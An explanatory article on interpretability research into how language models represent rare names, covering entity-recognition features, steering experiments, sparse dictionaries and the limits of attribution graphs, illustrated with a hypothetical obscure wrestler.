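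A name's frequency mattered more than its length. Morand and colleagues sorted the test names by number of tokens and by how often each occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Models could often regenerate a common name of several tokens, but did much worse with rare names. Longer names tend to be rarer, so the two effects are hard to separate completely, but having several tokens does not by itself prevent a model from storing a name in one vector.

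The vector does have room for a rare name. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted a vector until the model wrote a chosen name from it, which worked for almost any name of reasonable length. Models seem to leave rare spellings out of the last vector because they can usually look back at the text. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, including ones it could not have written from memory. Under the same conditions it reproduced at most 19% of the random sequences, apparently because it could not identify where they began.

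The failures show what a vector may contain when it lacks the exact spelling. These are some of the names that Phi-2 got wrong without the sentence:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Major | John Major |
| IGLS | GLIS |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |

"Yangon" is the modern name of Rangoon, so the model identified the city but did not reproduce the spelling. "GLIS" has the right letters in the wrong order. Bjørndalen and Dæhlie are different Norwegian skiers, and the last pair are both Korean names. For Dravchenko, the equivalent error would be to write the name of a better-known Ukrainian wrestler. The vector would then represent what kind of person he is but not which person. Some of that information could come from the words before the name, which the model had already read when the researchers saved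 each vector.

Morand and colleagues also looked for where Phi-2 assembles a name. They switched off one attention or MLP block at a time and compared the resulting vector with the original. After the first layer, no single block made much difference. But in Llama2-7B, replacing the output of one early block closed about half the gap between failed and successful splits of a word. Names might depend on more layers than words do, but these results come from different models and different tests. Other blocks can compensate more easily for a missing block than for one that carries information about the wrong word.

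### Information at other positions

The last token's vector may miss part of a name. Morand and colleagues averaged the vectors for all of a name's tokens and found that Phi-2 could reproduce the spelling more often from the average than from the last vector alone. At the input layer, where the vectors are token embeddings, exact matches rose from 33% to 51%. The average doesn't preserve token order, which led to errors such as "YALIT" for "ITALY".

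Averaging had the opposite effect on facts. The researchers trained a linear map on 50 landmarks to convert a landmark's vector into its country's vector, then had Phi-2 write the country's name. Using the vector at the last name token, this gave the right country for 74% of new landmarks. Averaging the vectors over the name made it less accurate. So the spelling is partly spread over the tokens of a name, while facts are easier to extract from the last one. This fits the athlete study, where the heads that retrieve the sport mostly attend to the last name token.

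A model may also identify what a name refers to before reaching the end of it. Feucht and colleagues note that "The Eiff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, "Anton Drav" might be enough to identify Dravchenko, though "Anton Dr" would not be.

Facts that come from the prompt may be stored outside the name's tokens. *Slot Machines* (2026) studies how Qwen3-32B keeps track of eight characters. A user describes each one in four sentences that imply a trait such as bravery or patience. Probes indicated that a single token position can carry information about more than one character. Each description follows the character's name, so the vector at the name can't contain the trait. If an article names Dravchenko and then says that he wrestles, an analyst who examines only "chenko" will miss that fact.

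### Recognising the same entity

Testing for identity requires different mentions of the same entity and similar mentions of different ones. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, used a dataset that links each mention to the entity it refers to. "Georgia" may be the country or the US state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. They averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions and scored, on a scale where 1 is perfect, whether the vectors closest to that average belonged to the entity and whether the entity's own vectors were among them.

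In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names such as "Georgia" rose from 0.38 at Layer 0 to 0.87 at Layer 8. For entities with several names it rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. Entities whose names have almost no letters in common scored lower, such as 0.5 for Saski Baskonia, a basketball team that some texts call "Taugrés".

These scores show that mentions of the same entity are close together, but not necessarily because the model has identified the entity. Texts about the country of Georgia differ from texts about the state, so a vector that reflected only the topic would also separate them. Sakata and colleagues compared the models with word vectors that don't depend on context, but that comparison can't rule out this explanation. They also reduced each vector to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to choose the dimensions, so the separation may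 be less prominent in the full vector.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, intervened in the model itself. They looked for single MLP neurons that represent one entity, using 200 popular entities and several prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each neuron's activation at the last name token, so that $z$ measures how far it is from that neuron's usual level, and ranked the neurons by

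$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores highly if it responds to the name strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in Layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. Barack Obama's top neuron was in Layer 2, and it also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name. The top neuron for Paris was similarly stable across languages. This stability is better evidence that a neuron represents the entity than the same neuron ranking first for two identical strings.

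To test whether the neurons affect recall, the researchers multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3. A score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump barely changed. They found a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. They then replaced names in questions with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. The first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the 109 questions the model could answer with the real name. When they switched on another entity's neuron instead, the figure was 1.8%.

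The intervention with −3 doesn't show that the model normally depends on that one neuron, because it pushes the vector away from Obama instead of just removing the neuron's contribution. The other experiment provides stronger evidence, although Yona and colleagues chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the success rate. The results were also weaker in the other six models they tested, which may partly explain why Michael Jordan's facts depended on different neurons in Pythia 2.8B.

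Single neurons are unlikely to represent obscure people. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons in total, far fewer than the number of people and places in its training text, and training probably favours the ones that appear often, as it does in a sparse dictionary.

### Rare and invented names

Most of these experiments left out names like Dravchenko. Sakata and colleagues dropped entities with fewer than five mentions in their dataset, Yona and colleagues chose popular ones, and the athlete study included only people whose sport the model got right. Feucht and colleagues say they did not test fictional towns or people who are not famous.

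The best evidence on invented names comes from recombining real ones. Google DeepMind's team paired every single-token first name in their athlete data with every single-token surname. The MLPs in Pythia 2.8B wrote larger vectors to the residual stream for the known names than for the unknown pairings, starting as early as Layer 1. Since both groups contain the same first names and surnames, this suggests that the model responds to familiar combinations and not just to familiar parts.

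Models also respond to familiar combinations of tokens within words. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words, while keeping tokens that usually end a word at the end. A simple classifier distinguished the real words from the nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last token in Layer 13 of Llama2-7B. Its accuracy was only 61% using the vector at the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete.

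Dravchenko is a harder case than an invented name because the model has seen his name, but only a few times. The results on name frequency suggest that the vector at "chenko" would not contain his full spelling, but they don't show whether it would contain his identity or his sport. A model could retrieve the spelling from earlier in the text, but not a sport that the text never mentions. Training therefore rewards it for storing the sport, even if it never learns to write his name from one vector. To test whether it stores the sport, researchers could choose people whose names vary widely in frequency and don't reveal their sports, then check the same vectors for spelling, identity and sport.

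## What a dictionary shows when a name has no feature of its own

A dictionary with no feature for Dravchenko still shows active features at "chenko", because it rebuilds every vector from the features it has. The active features might respond to a fragment of his name, a category he belongs to, a fact about him, or whether the model recognises the name. All of them are also active for other people.

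| Kind of feature | Possible example at "chenko" | What else would activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | The token "chenko" | Any surname with that ending |
| Category | Athletes | Every athlete, famous or not |
| Attribute | Wrestling | Other wrestlers, and articles about the sport |
| Recognition | Names the model can recall facts about | LeBron James, San Francisco, "Yellow Submarine" |

Even the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a category feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions. The name of an obscure castle with no feature of its own might activate that feature, and the name of a London borough without its own feature might activate one for British places.

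The vector at the last name token can also contain specific facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined two attention heads in Gemma-2-2B that copy facts from the last name token to the end of the prompt. One head promoted words such as "Germany" and "Westfalen" for Detmold, a German town, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic". Some words were more loosely related, such as "Volkswagen" for Detmold.

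An attribute feature doesn't show whether the model recalled the attribute or guessed it. A wrestling feature active at "chenko" can't be a response to the word "sport", which comes later in the prompt, but it could be a response to the type of surname.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando's team mainly wanted to find features for recognition. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The team acknowledges that a model could get some answers right by guessing. A city's name, for instance, often indicates its country.

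They then ran Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries on the vector at the last name token, and scored each feature $j$ by how often it was active on known and unknown entities:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7, for players. To find features that worked for every type of entity, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities, and excluded any feature active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

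In Gemma-2-2B, the best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around Layer 9 and then levelled off. The researchers found similar features in Gemma-2-9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different company and has a different set of dictionaries.

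Neither feature is a perfect detector. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the two Gemma-2-2B features on 800 entities that Ferrando's team had held back. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with 0.745. The unknown-entity feature was active on only 53% of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, and the known-entity feature on 6%. So the unknown-entity feature being off at "chenko" is little evidence that the model has learned about Dravchenko.

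Token predictability alone is unlikely to explain these features, although "Jordan" is easier to predict after "Michael" than a rare surname would be. Ferrando and colleagues measured the correlation between a token's predicted probability and each feature's activation in Gemma-2-2B on ordinary web text. It was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity one. The features could still depend on whether a combination of tokens is familiar.

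A small experiment on GPT-2 small suggests how a model could detect familiar combinations. Researchers compared five familiar phrases, such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", with five made-up ones, such as "Shark car" and "Time swing". They found a neuron in the first MLP that was active on the familiar phrases and almost inactive on the others. Its most informative input came from head 7 of the first attention layer, where Kamoda and colleagues also found a preference for pairs such as "Albert" and "Einstein". This head attends almost entirely to the previous token on a familiar pair, but spreads its attention over about five tokens on an unfamiliar one, which lowers the neuron's input.

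The researchers then used the weights of the head and the neuron to list other pairs the model should recognise. The list included "Tom Brady", "Emma Stone" and "Super Bowl", but also "Pope Anna", "Italian Hills" and "electrical flowers". A mechanism like this detects only whether two neighbouring tokens seem to belong together. It could treat an invented surname made of common fragments as familiar, and it can't by itself check a name like Dravchenko's, which has a first name and three surname fragments.

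### What recognition does to the answer

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the model's willingness to answer. They took 100 questions about unknown entities and steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The strengths ranged from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the vector itself, and were applied at the last name token and at the tokens that end the user's message.

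Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question, and it could make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals.

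Part of the effect seems to come from attention. The heads that copy facts from a name attend to it more when the entity is known. Steering with the known-entity feature increased this attention, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced it. The model may therefore retrieve less from a name it represents as unknown, even if it has stored some information about that entity.

Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, show the process in more detail. Michael Batkin is an invented person, and when a user asks which sport he plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, Jordan-specific features activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. A separate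 path from Jordan's features leads to "basketball".

Researchers tested this account by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work were large compared with the features' ordinary activations.

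Outside the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers instead of declining. It completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The Dravchenko prompt has the same form, so the model's answer of "wrestling" isn't a sign that it recognises him.

### Steering beyond the natural range

A very large intervention can change the answer through computations that the model wouldn't normally use. Che and Li therefore repeated the steering on Gemma-2-2B with different strengths. Steering the unknown-entity feature at the low end of the original range raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. Changing the feature only at the last token of the name, and keeping it within the values it takes on ordinary questions, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Pushing the feature beyond its natural range at the same token raised the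 share by 12 points.

They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. The model declined questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-entity questions into the known-entity questions reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying it in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

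This doesn't rule out a role for the unknown-entity direction. Ferrando's team removed it from every layer and position, while Che and Li changed only one position, so other parts of the model could have compensated. Che and Li also calculated a direction without a dictionary, by taking the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown entities. Removing this direction at the last name token eliminated 61% of the gap in Gemma-2-2B, so the vector seems to contain more information about recognition than either dictionary feature does.

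A direction that detects invented names perfectly may not make the model decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that separates real from fake entities. When a user asks for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, a late layer mostly promotes "Nor", the first fragment of the name. The detection direction pushes against refusal, and removing it hardly changes the prediction. An active unknown-entity feature would show that the model has detected something unusual about a name, but the answer might not depend on that feature.

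### Recognition is not identity

A known-entity feature that responds to Michael Jordan, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine" shows, at most, that the model has something to recall about each of them. It can't explain why the model associates Jordan with basketball.

Che and Li found direct evidence of this difference by asking a model questions about the same entity under a common name and a rare one. The video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, for example, also goes by "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, and the known-entity feature was more active. Copying the full vector at the last name token from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points, so the useful information was in the vector but not in that feature.

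A model can also recognise a name without having learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named one he didn't write. Its known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared recognition and factual accuracy in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, including athletes. A linear probe separated famous from invented names in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. A measure of how widely activity spreads across MLP neurons separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

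Factual accuracy was much lower. In order of size, the four models answered correctly in all five attempts for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Some failures came from truncated answers or strict grading, but more lenient grading raised the counts only to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement. Despite the clear internal signal, the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

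For Dravchenko, the relevant comparison is between obscure real athletes and invented ones. A probe that could separate those groups would show only that his name is familiar to the model. To show that the model has stored his identity, researchers would need to find information that distinguishes him from other obscure wrestlers.

### Why the feature might be missing

The model may have a direction for Dravchenko that the dictionary failed to learn. Yona and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each affect recall about one popular person or place, so models can have directions for at least some individual entities.

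The model may instead represent him as a combination of attributes, such as Ukrainian, male, wrestler, his weight class and his generation. The dictionary might then have a feature for each attribute but none for him. Or the model may have learned very little about him, in which case the features at "chenko" might reflect only the form of his name.

The most useful tests separate these explanations by what they predict:

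| Test | Missed direction | Combination | Hardly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know facts about him that it couldn't guess from his name? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does anything specific to him remain after removing the attributes he shares with others? | Yes | No | No |
| Do his facts survive if the reconstruction replaces the vector at "chenko"? | Probably not | Yes, if the dictionary has the attributes | There are none to preserve |

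Specific information is the hardest to test for. Researchers could find a candidate direction without a dictionary by averaging the vectors at "chenko" over many sentences that contain his name, then subtracting the average for other Ukrainian wrestlers. But this direction could reflect the spelling, since "Dr" and "av" distinguish him from other wrestlers even if the model has stored nothing about him. To be evidence of specific information, the direction would have to affect which facts the model gives about him, and preferably also do so when an article spells his name differently.

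Finding such a direction doesn't immediately rule out a combination, because a sum of directions is itself a direction. Write the man's average vector as

$$v = \sum_k a_k u_k + r$$

where each $u_k$ is the direction for an attribute, $a_k$ is its strength, and $r$ is what remains. If the model uses only a combination, $r$ should contain nothing that helps to identify him. If removing $r$ impairs the model's recall of his birthplace, club and weight class, while removing a similar remainder for another wrestler doesn't, the model probably has something specific to Dravchenko. Researchers would need good attribute directions for this test, since a missing one would leave part of a combination in $r$.

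The explanations can also be true together. The model might represent his nationality and sport through shared attributes, add a weak direction for him specifically, and store almost no other information about him. Einstein's dictionary feature may be a mixture, because Leask and colleagues could only partly explain such features as sums of simpler directions.

### How many people a few features can identify

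Simple counting shows that a combination could identify a very large number of people. If five out of 1,000 attribute features are active, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 8.25 \times 10^{12}$$

That is about 1,000 sets for every person alive. Real vectors often activate many more than five features, and differences in their strength would allow further distinctions.

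Most of these sets don't describe a possible person, however. Nobody would fit a set that consists of five birthplaces. Suppose instead that the five features specify one of 200 countries, 50 sports, two sexes, ten birth decades and ten weight classes. The number of descriptions is then

$$200 \times 50 \times 2 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

This is about four million times smaller than the first count. It would still be enough if the descriptions were spread evenly, but people tend to share them. Several male Ukrainian wrestlers born in the same decade may compete at the same weight. The model would need at least one more detail, such as a club, to tell Dravchenko from the others.

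The dictionary also has to preserve that detail. Templeton's team reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, which leaves room for a good deal of reconstruction error. But even a much better dictionary could lose the part that identifies one man. Suppose that the vectors for Dravchenko and a similar wrestler are

$$x_D = c + d_D, \qquad x_O = c + d_O$$

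where the shared part $c$ has length 1, and the distinctive parts $d_D$ and $d_O$ each have length 0.1 and are perpendicular to $c$. The distinctive part makes up only about 1% of each vector's squared length. A dictionary that rebuilds $c$ and nothing else captures the other 99%, yet gives both men exactly the same reconstruction.

Researchers can check for this by training two classifiers to distinguish the two men, one on the full vectors and one on the feature activations. The test sentences should differ from those used in training, so that neither classifier can rely on context. If only the classifier trained on the full vectors succeeds, the distinguishing information is probably in the reconstruction error. That information could be a direction for Dravchenko or an attribute that the dictionary lacks, and this result would not show which. If both succeed, they may be relying on spelling,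 and the researchers would still have to test whether the difference affects the facts the model recalls.

### Features with an entity's name on them

The reverse problem occurs when a feature has a specific label but is active on much broader content. The best-known example is Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well text that activated the feature matched its description, from 0 (the description was irrelevant) to 3 (it clearly identified the text).

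The strongest activations were clearly about the bridge. But critics pointed out that, by these ratings, the bridge was typically irrelevant to the text when the feature was active. They argued that a label based on the strongest examples describes only those examples. Templeton's team also chose this feature partly because its meaning seemed straightforward, so it isn't representative of how well labels fit.

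One reply to this criticism is that weak activations usually matter less to the model's output. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 tokens. On 60 of them its activation is 1 and the text is irrelevant to the label, while on the other 40 its activation is 10 and the label fits. The label fits only 40% of the tokens, but those tokens account for

$$\frac{40 \times 10}{60 \times 1 + 40 \times 10} \approx 87\%$$

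of the total activation. This makes the label more reasonable, but the weak activations may still matter when several features combine. Steering the model with the feature does little to settle what they mean, because the famous demonstration of the bridge feature set it to ten times its normal maximum.

A feature named after a famous Ukrainian wrestler might likewise be weakly active at "chenko". At that strength, the feature might represent Ukrainian wrestlers in general, so its activity doesn't show that the model has confused Dravchenko with the famous man. If the feature is about as active when invented Ukrainian names replace Dravchenko in the sentence, it is probably responding to the type of surname.

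## How an attribution graph loses a name

An attribution graph can connect an answer to a name only through features active on the name. For Dravchenko, these may all be features he shares with other people. In that case, anything the model computed about him in particular is in nodes that nobody can interpret or trace further back.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start from a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. They tested this on a small 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder for that model, which had 10 million features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

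A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular one. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model with two corrections. First, they add back the reconstruction error at every layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

$$e^{\ell}_t = y^{\ell}_t - \hat y^{\ell}_t$$

where $y^{\ell}_t$ is the MLP's real output and $\hat y^{\ell}_t$ is the transcoder's prediction. Second, they freeze the attention patterns, meaning the weights that each position gives to the others, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream before each step. Both keep their values from the original run. On that one prompt, the local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

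With these quantities fixed, a feature's effect on the input of a later feature is linear. The edge from source $i$ to target $j$ is

$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

where $a_i$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{i \to j}$ adds up every route from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum of a target's incoming edges is its preactivation, the number that determines whether it switches on:

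$$h_j = \sum_i A_{i \to j}$$

The graph has nodes for input tokens, active features, errors and the most likely next tokens. From a feature, an analyst can trace incoming edges back to the input tokens. An error node has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. The error depends on the text through a computation inside the MLP that the transcoder failed to capture, but the graph treats the error as a constant.

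Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If $\bar A$ is the resulting table of edges, then

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, whatever their length. This gives every node a total influence on the answer. By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total, then prune the edges between them more lightly. About one node in ten survives, and one edge in 500.

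### Michael Jordan

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. The attribution graph for this prompt has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features for naming a sport, and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the name through basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some of the name's features also have direct edges to the answer, which attention carries without passing through another MLP.

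At the "Jordan" token, one feature in Layer 1 responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Layer 1 is the first layer where a transcoder feature could identify the pair, because this model has no MLP in Layer 0. Other features respond to "Michael", to other celebrities, or to Jordan and several unrelated things. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues grouped all of these by hand into a supernode because each was partly relevant to this prompt. When they suppressed the supernode, the score for "basketball" changed a lot but the sport features changed much less, as one would expect if the two paths run in parallel.

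Another graph for Jordan has no group for him. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program for making these graphs and uses it on Gemma-2-2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". The published annotation has groups for sports, playing, basketball and Spanish text. Several features that are active at "Jordan" are in the basketball group. This could be accurate if the model goes almost directly from the name to the sport. Even so, an annotated graph can include a fact about a very famous person without having a group for that person.

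### An invented graph for a rare name

Suppose an analyst makes a graph for "Anton Dravchenko competes in the sport of". A wrestling feature at "of" has a preactivation of 10, with these inputs:

| Source | Contribution | Where the trace leads |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for sport | 2 | The token "sport" |
| Features for athletes | 3 | "competes" and the fragments of the name |
| Error node at "chenko" | 5 | Nowhere |

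The graph does not show where half of the cause comes from. The error node might contain information the model learned about Dravchenko. It might instead contain a guess based on his surname, if the transcoder has no good feature for that type of surname, or some other detail of the sentence that the transcoder reconstructed badly. A large error node is therefore not evidence that the model retrieved information about him.

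For an equally obscure Ukrainian who competes in judo, the sport feature could still contribute 2 and the athlete features 3. If the error node contributes −1 instead of 5, the wrestling feature drops to 4, and a judo feature may outweigh it. The visible inputs to the wrestling feature would be the same for both men, and the difference in the answer would come entirely from the error. An analyst who saw only the features in Dravchenko's graph might conclude that the model had guessed, even though it had distinguished him from the other man.

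### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of errors. *Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the answer. *Replacement*, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the answer that runs from tokens through features, without starting at an error.

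The invented graph shows how different these can be. Assume that the wrestling feature is the only input to the answer, and that the sport and athlete features get all their input from tokens. The answer and the wrestling feature then each have a weight of 1, the sport feature 0.2 and the athlete features 0.3. Only the wrestling feature has any input from errors, so

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.3} = 0.80$$

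$$\text{replacement} = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50$$

A completeness of 0.80 sounds good, but the graph still can't distinguish Dravchenko from the judo athlete.

These scores are similar to ones from real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Both pairs of scores come from a single prompt. Each score also averages over the whole graph, so a prompt made mostly of common words could score well even if nearly all the error fell on the name.

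Lower reconstruction error doesn't always lead to better graphs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested transcoders for GPT-2 with an added linear shortcut from input to output. These had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better. The researchers suspect that the shortcut passes errors from earlier layers on to later ones.

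### Missing features

In the simplest case, an attribution graph loses a name because the dictionary has no feature for it. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the reconstruction error to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model might have learned. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, in which Dravchenko's name would have appeared only about 16 times.

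The Haiku transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% on a normalised scale, with an average of 235 active features per token. For the 18-layer model, the error was 11.5% with 88 active features. Both error figures are averages, and the error on rare names could be much higher.

In the most extreme example, a user sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to the words that had activated them. They point out that the prompt was very unlike the typical text on which a transcoder performs best. "Dravchenko" is also an unfamiliar sequence of fragments, but it's a much milder case because "chenko" is a common surname ending and the rest of the sentence is ordinary English.

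When a feature is absent from a graph, it can be hard to tell whether the dictionary or the model is responsible. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they investigated, they found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line ending in that word. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

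### Broken chains

A dictionary can have a feature for a name in one layer and lack one in another. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so information becomes a smaller share of the stream unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. If one had been missing, an analyst working backward could not have traced the path past that layer.

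Rare names are more exposed to this. Suppose that a path needs seven features and that each layer's dictionary independently has a 90% chance of containing the right one. The chance of an unbroken path is

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

If each layer has only a 50% chance, it is

$$0.5^7 \approx 0.8\%$$

Real layers aren't independent, and information can skip a layer through the residual stream, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the chance falls.

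A cross-layer transcoder reduces the problem because one feature can write to many layers. In the Copenhagen example, it replaced the seven-step path with features in Layer 1. For one capital-city analogy, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. However, the shorter path may not reflect how the model works. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening.

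When a name spans several tokens, the graph also has to connect features across positions. If the "av" in "Dravchenko" relays information about "Dr" to "chenko", as middle tokens do in artificially split words, the graph could trace that route only if the dictionary had a feature at "av" for surnames beginning with "Drav". Such a feature would itself be rare, and without it the route would end in an error node at "av".

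### Pruning

Pruning may remove a name's feature from a graph that originally contained it. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one made-up acronym with four different settings:

| Share of influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the answer, so it can prune a node that explains why the model chose that answer over another. Suppose features for sport and athletes contribute 9.9 to each of "wrestling" and "judo", and a weak Dravchenko feature adds 0.1 to "wrestling" alone. The Dravchenko feature supplies only 1% of the input to "wrestling", so pruning could easily remove it, even though it accounts for the whole difference between the two sports. Hanna and colleagues let users compute a graph for the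 difference between two possible outputs. Direct contributions that favour both outputs equally then cancel, which would help a weak feature like this one stand out.

Pruning does less damage when the concept is common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* pruned much more harshly, leaving only 40 to 80 features in each graph of Gemma-2-2B. Each of its 100 prompts asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. Features for that state or country survived in 99 of the 100 graphs.

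An analyst can also undo pruning by changing the threshold, but that can't restore a feature the dictionary never learned. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found another reason to leave some of the simplification to pruning. For a graph of a given final size, they got the best results by using transcoders that activated roughly five to ten times as many features as they wanted to keep, and then pruning the excess.

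### Labels made by hand

Analysts usually know what a prompt is about before they label its graph. They might put a feature for "chenko", one for Ukrainian surnames and one for a better-known wrestler into a single group and call it "Dravchenko". The annotated graph would then seem to trace the answer to Dravchenko, even though every feature in the group is also active for other people. Grouping by hand can therefore add a name the features don't support, as well as hide one they do.

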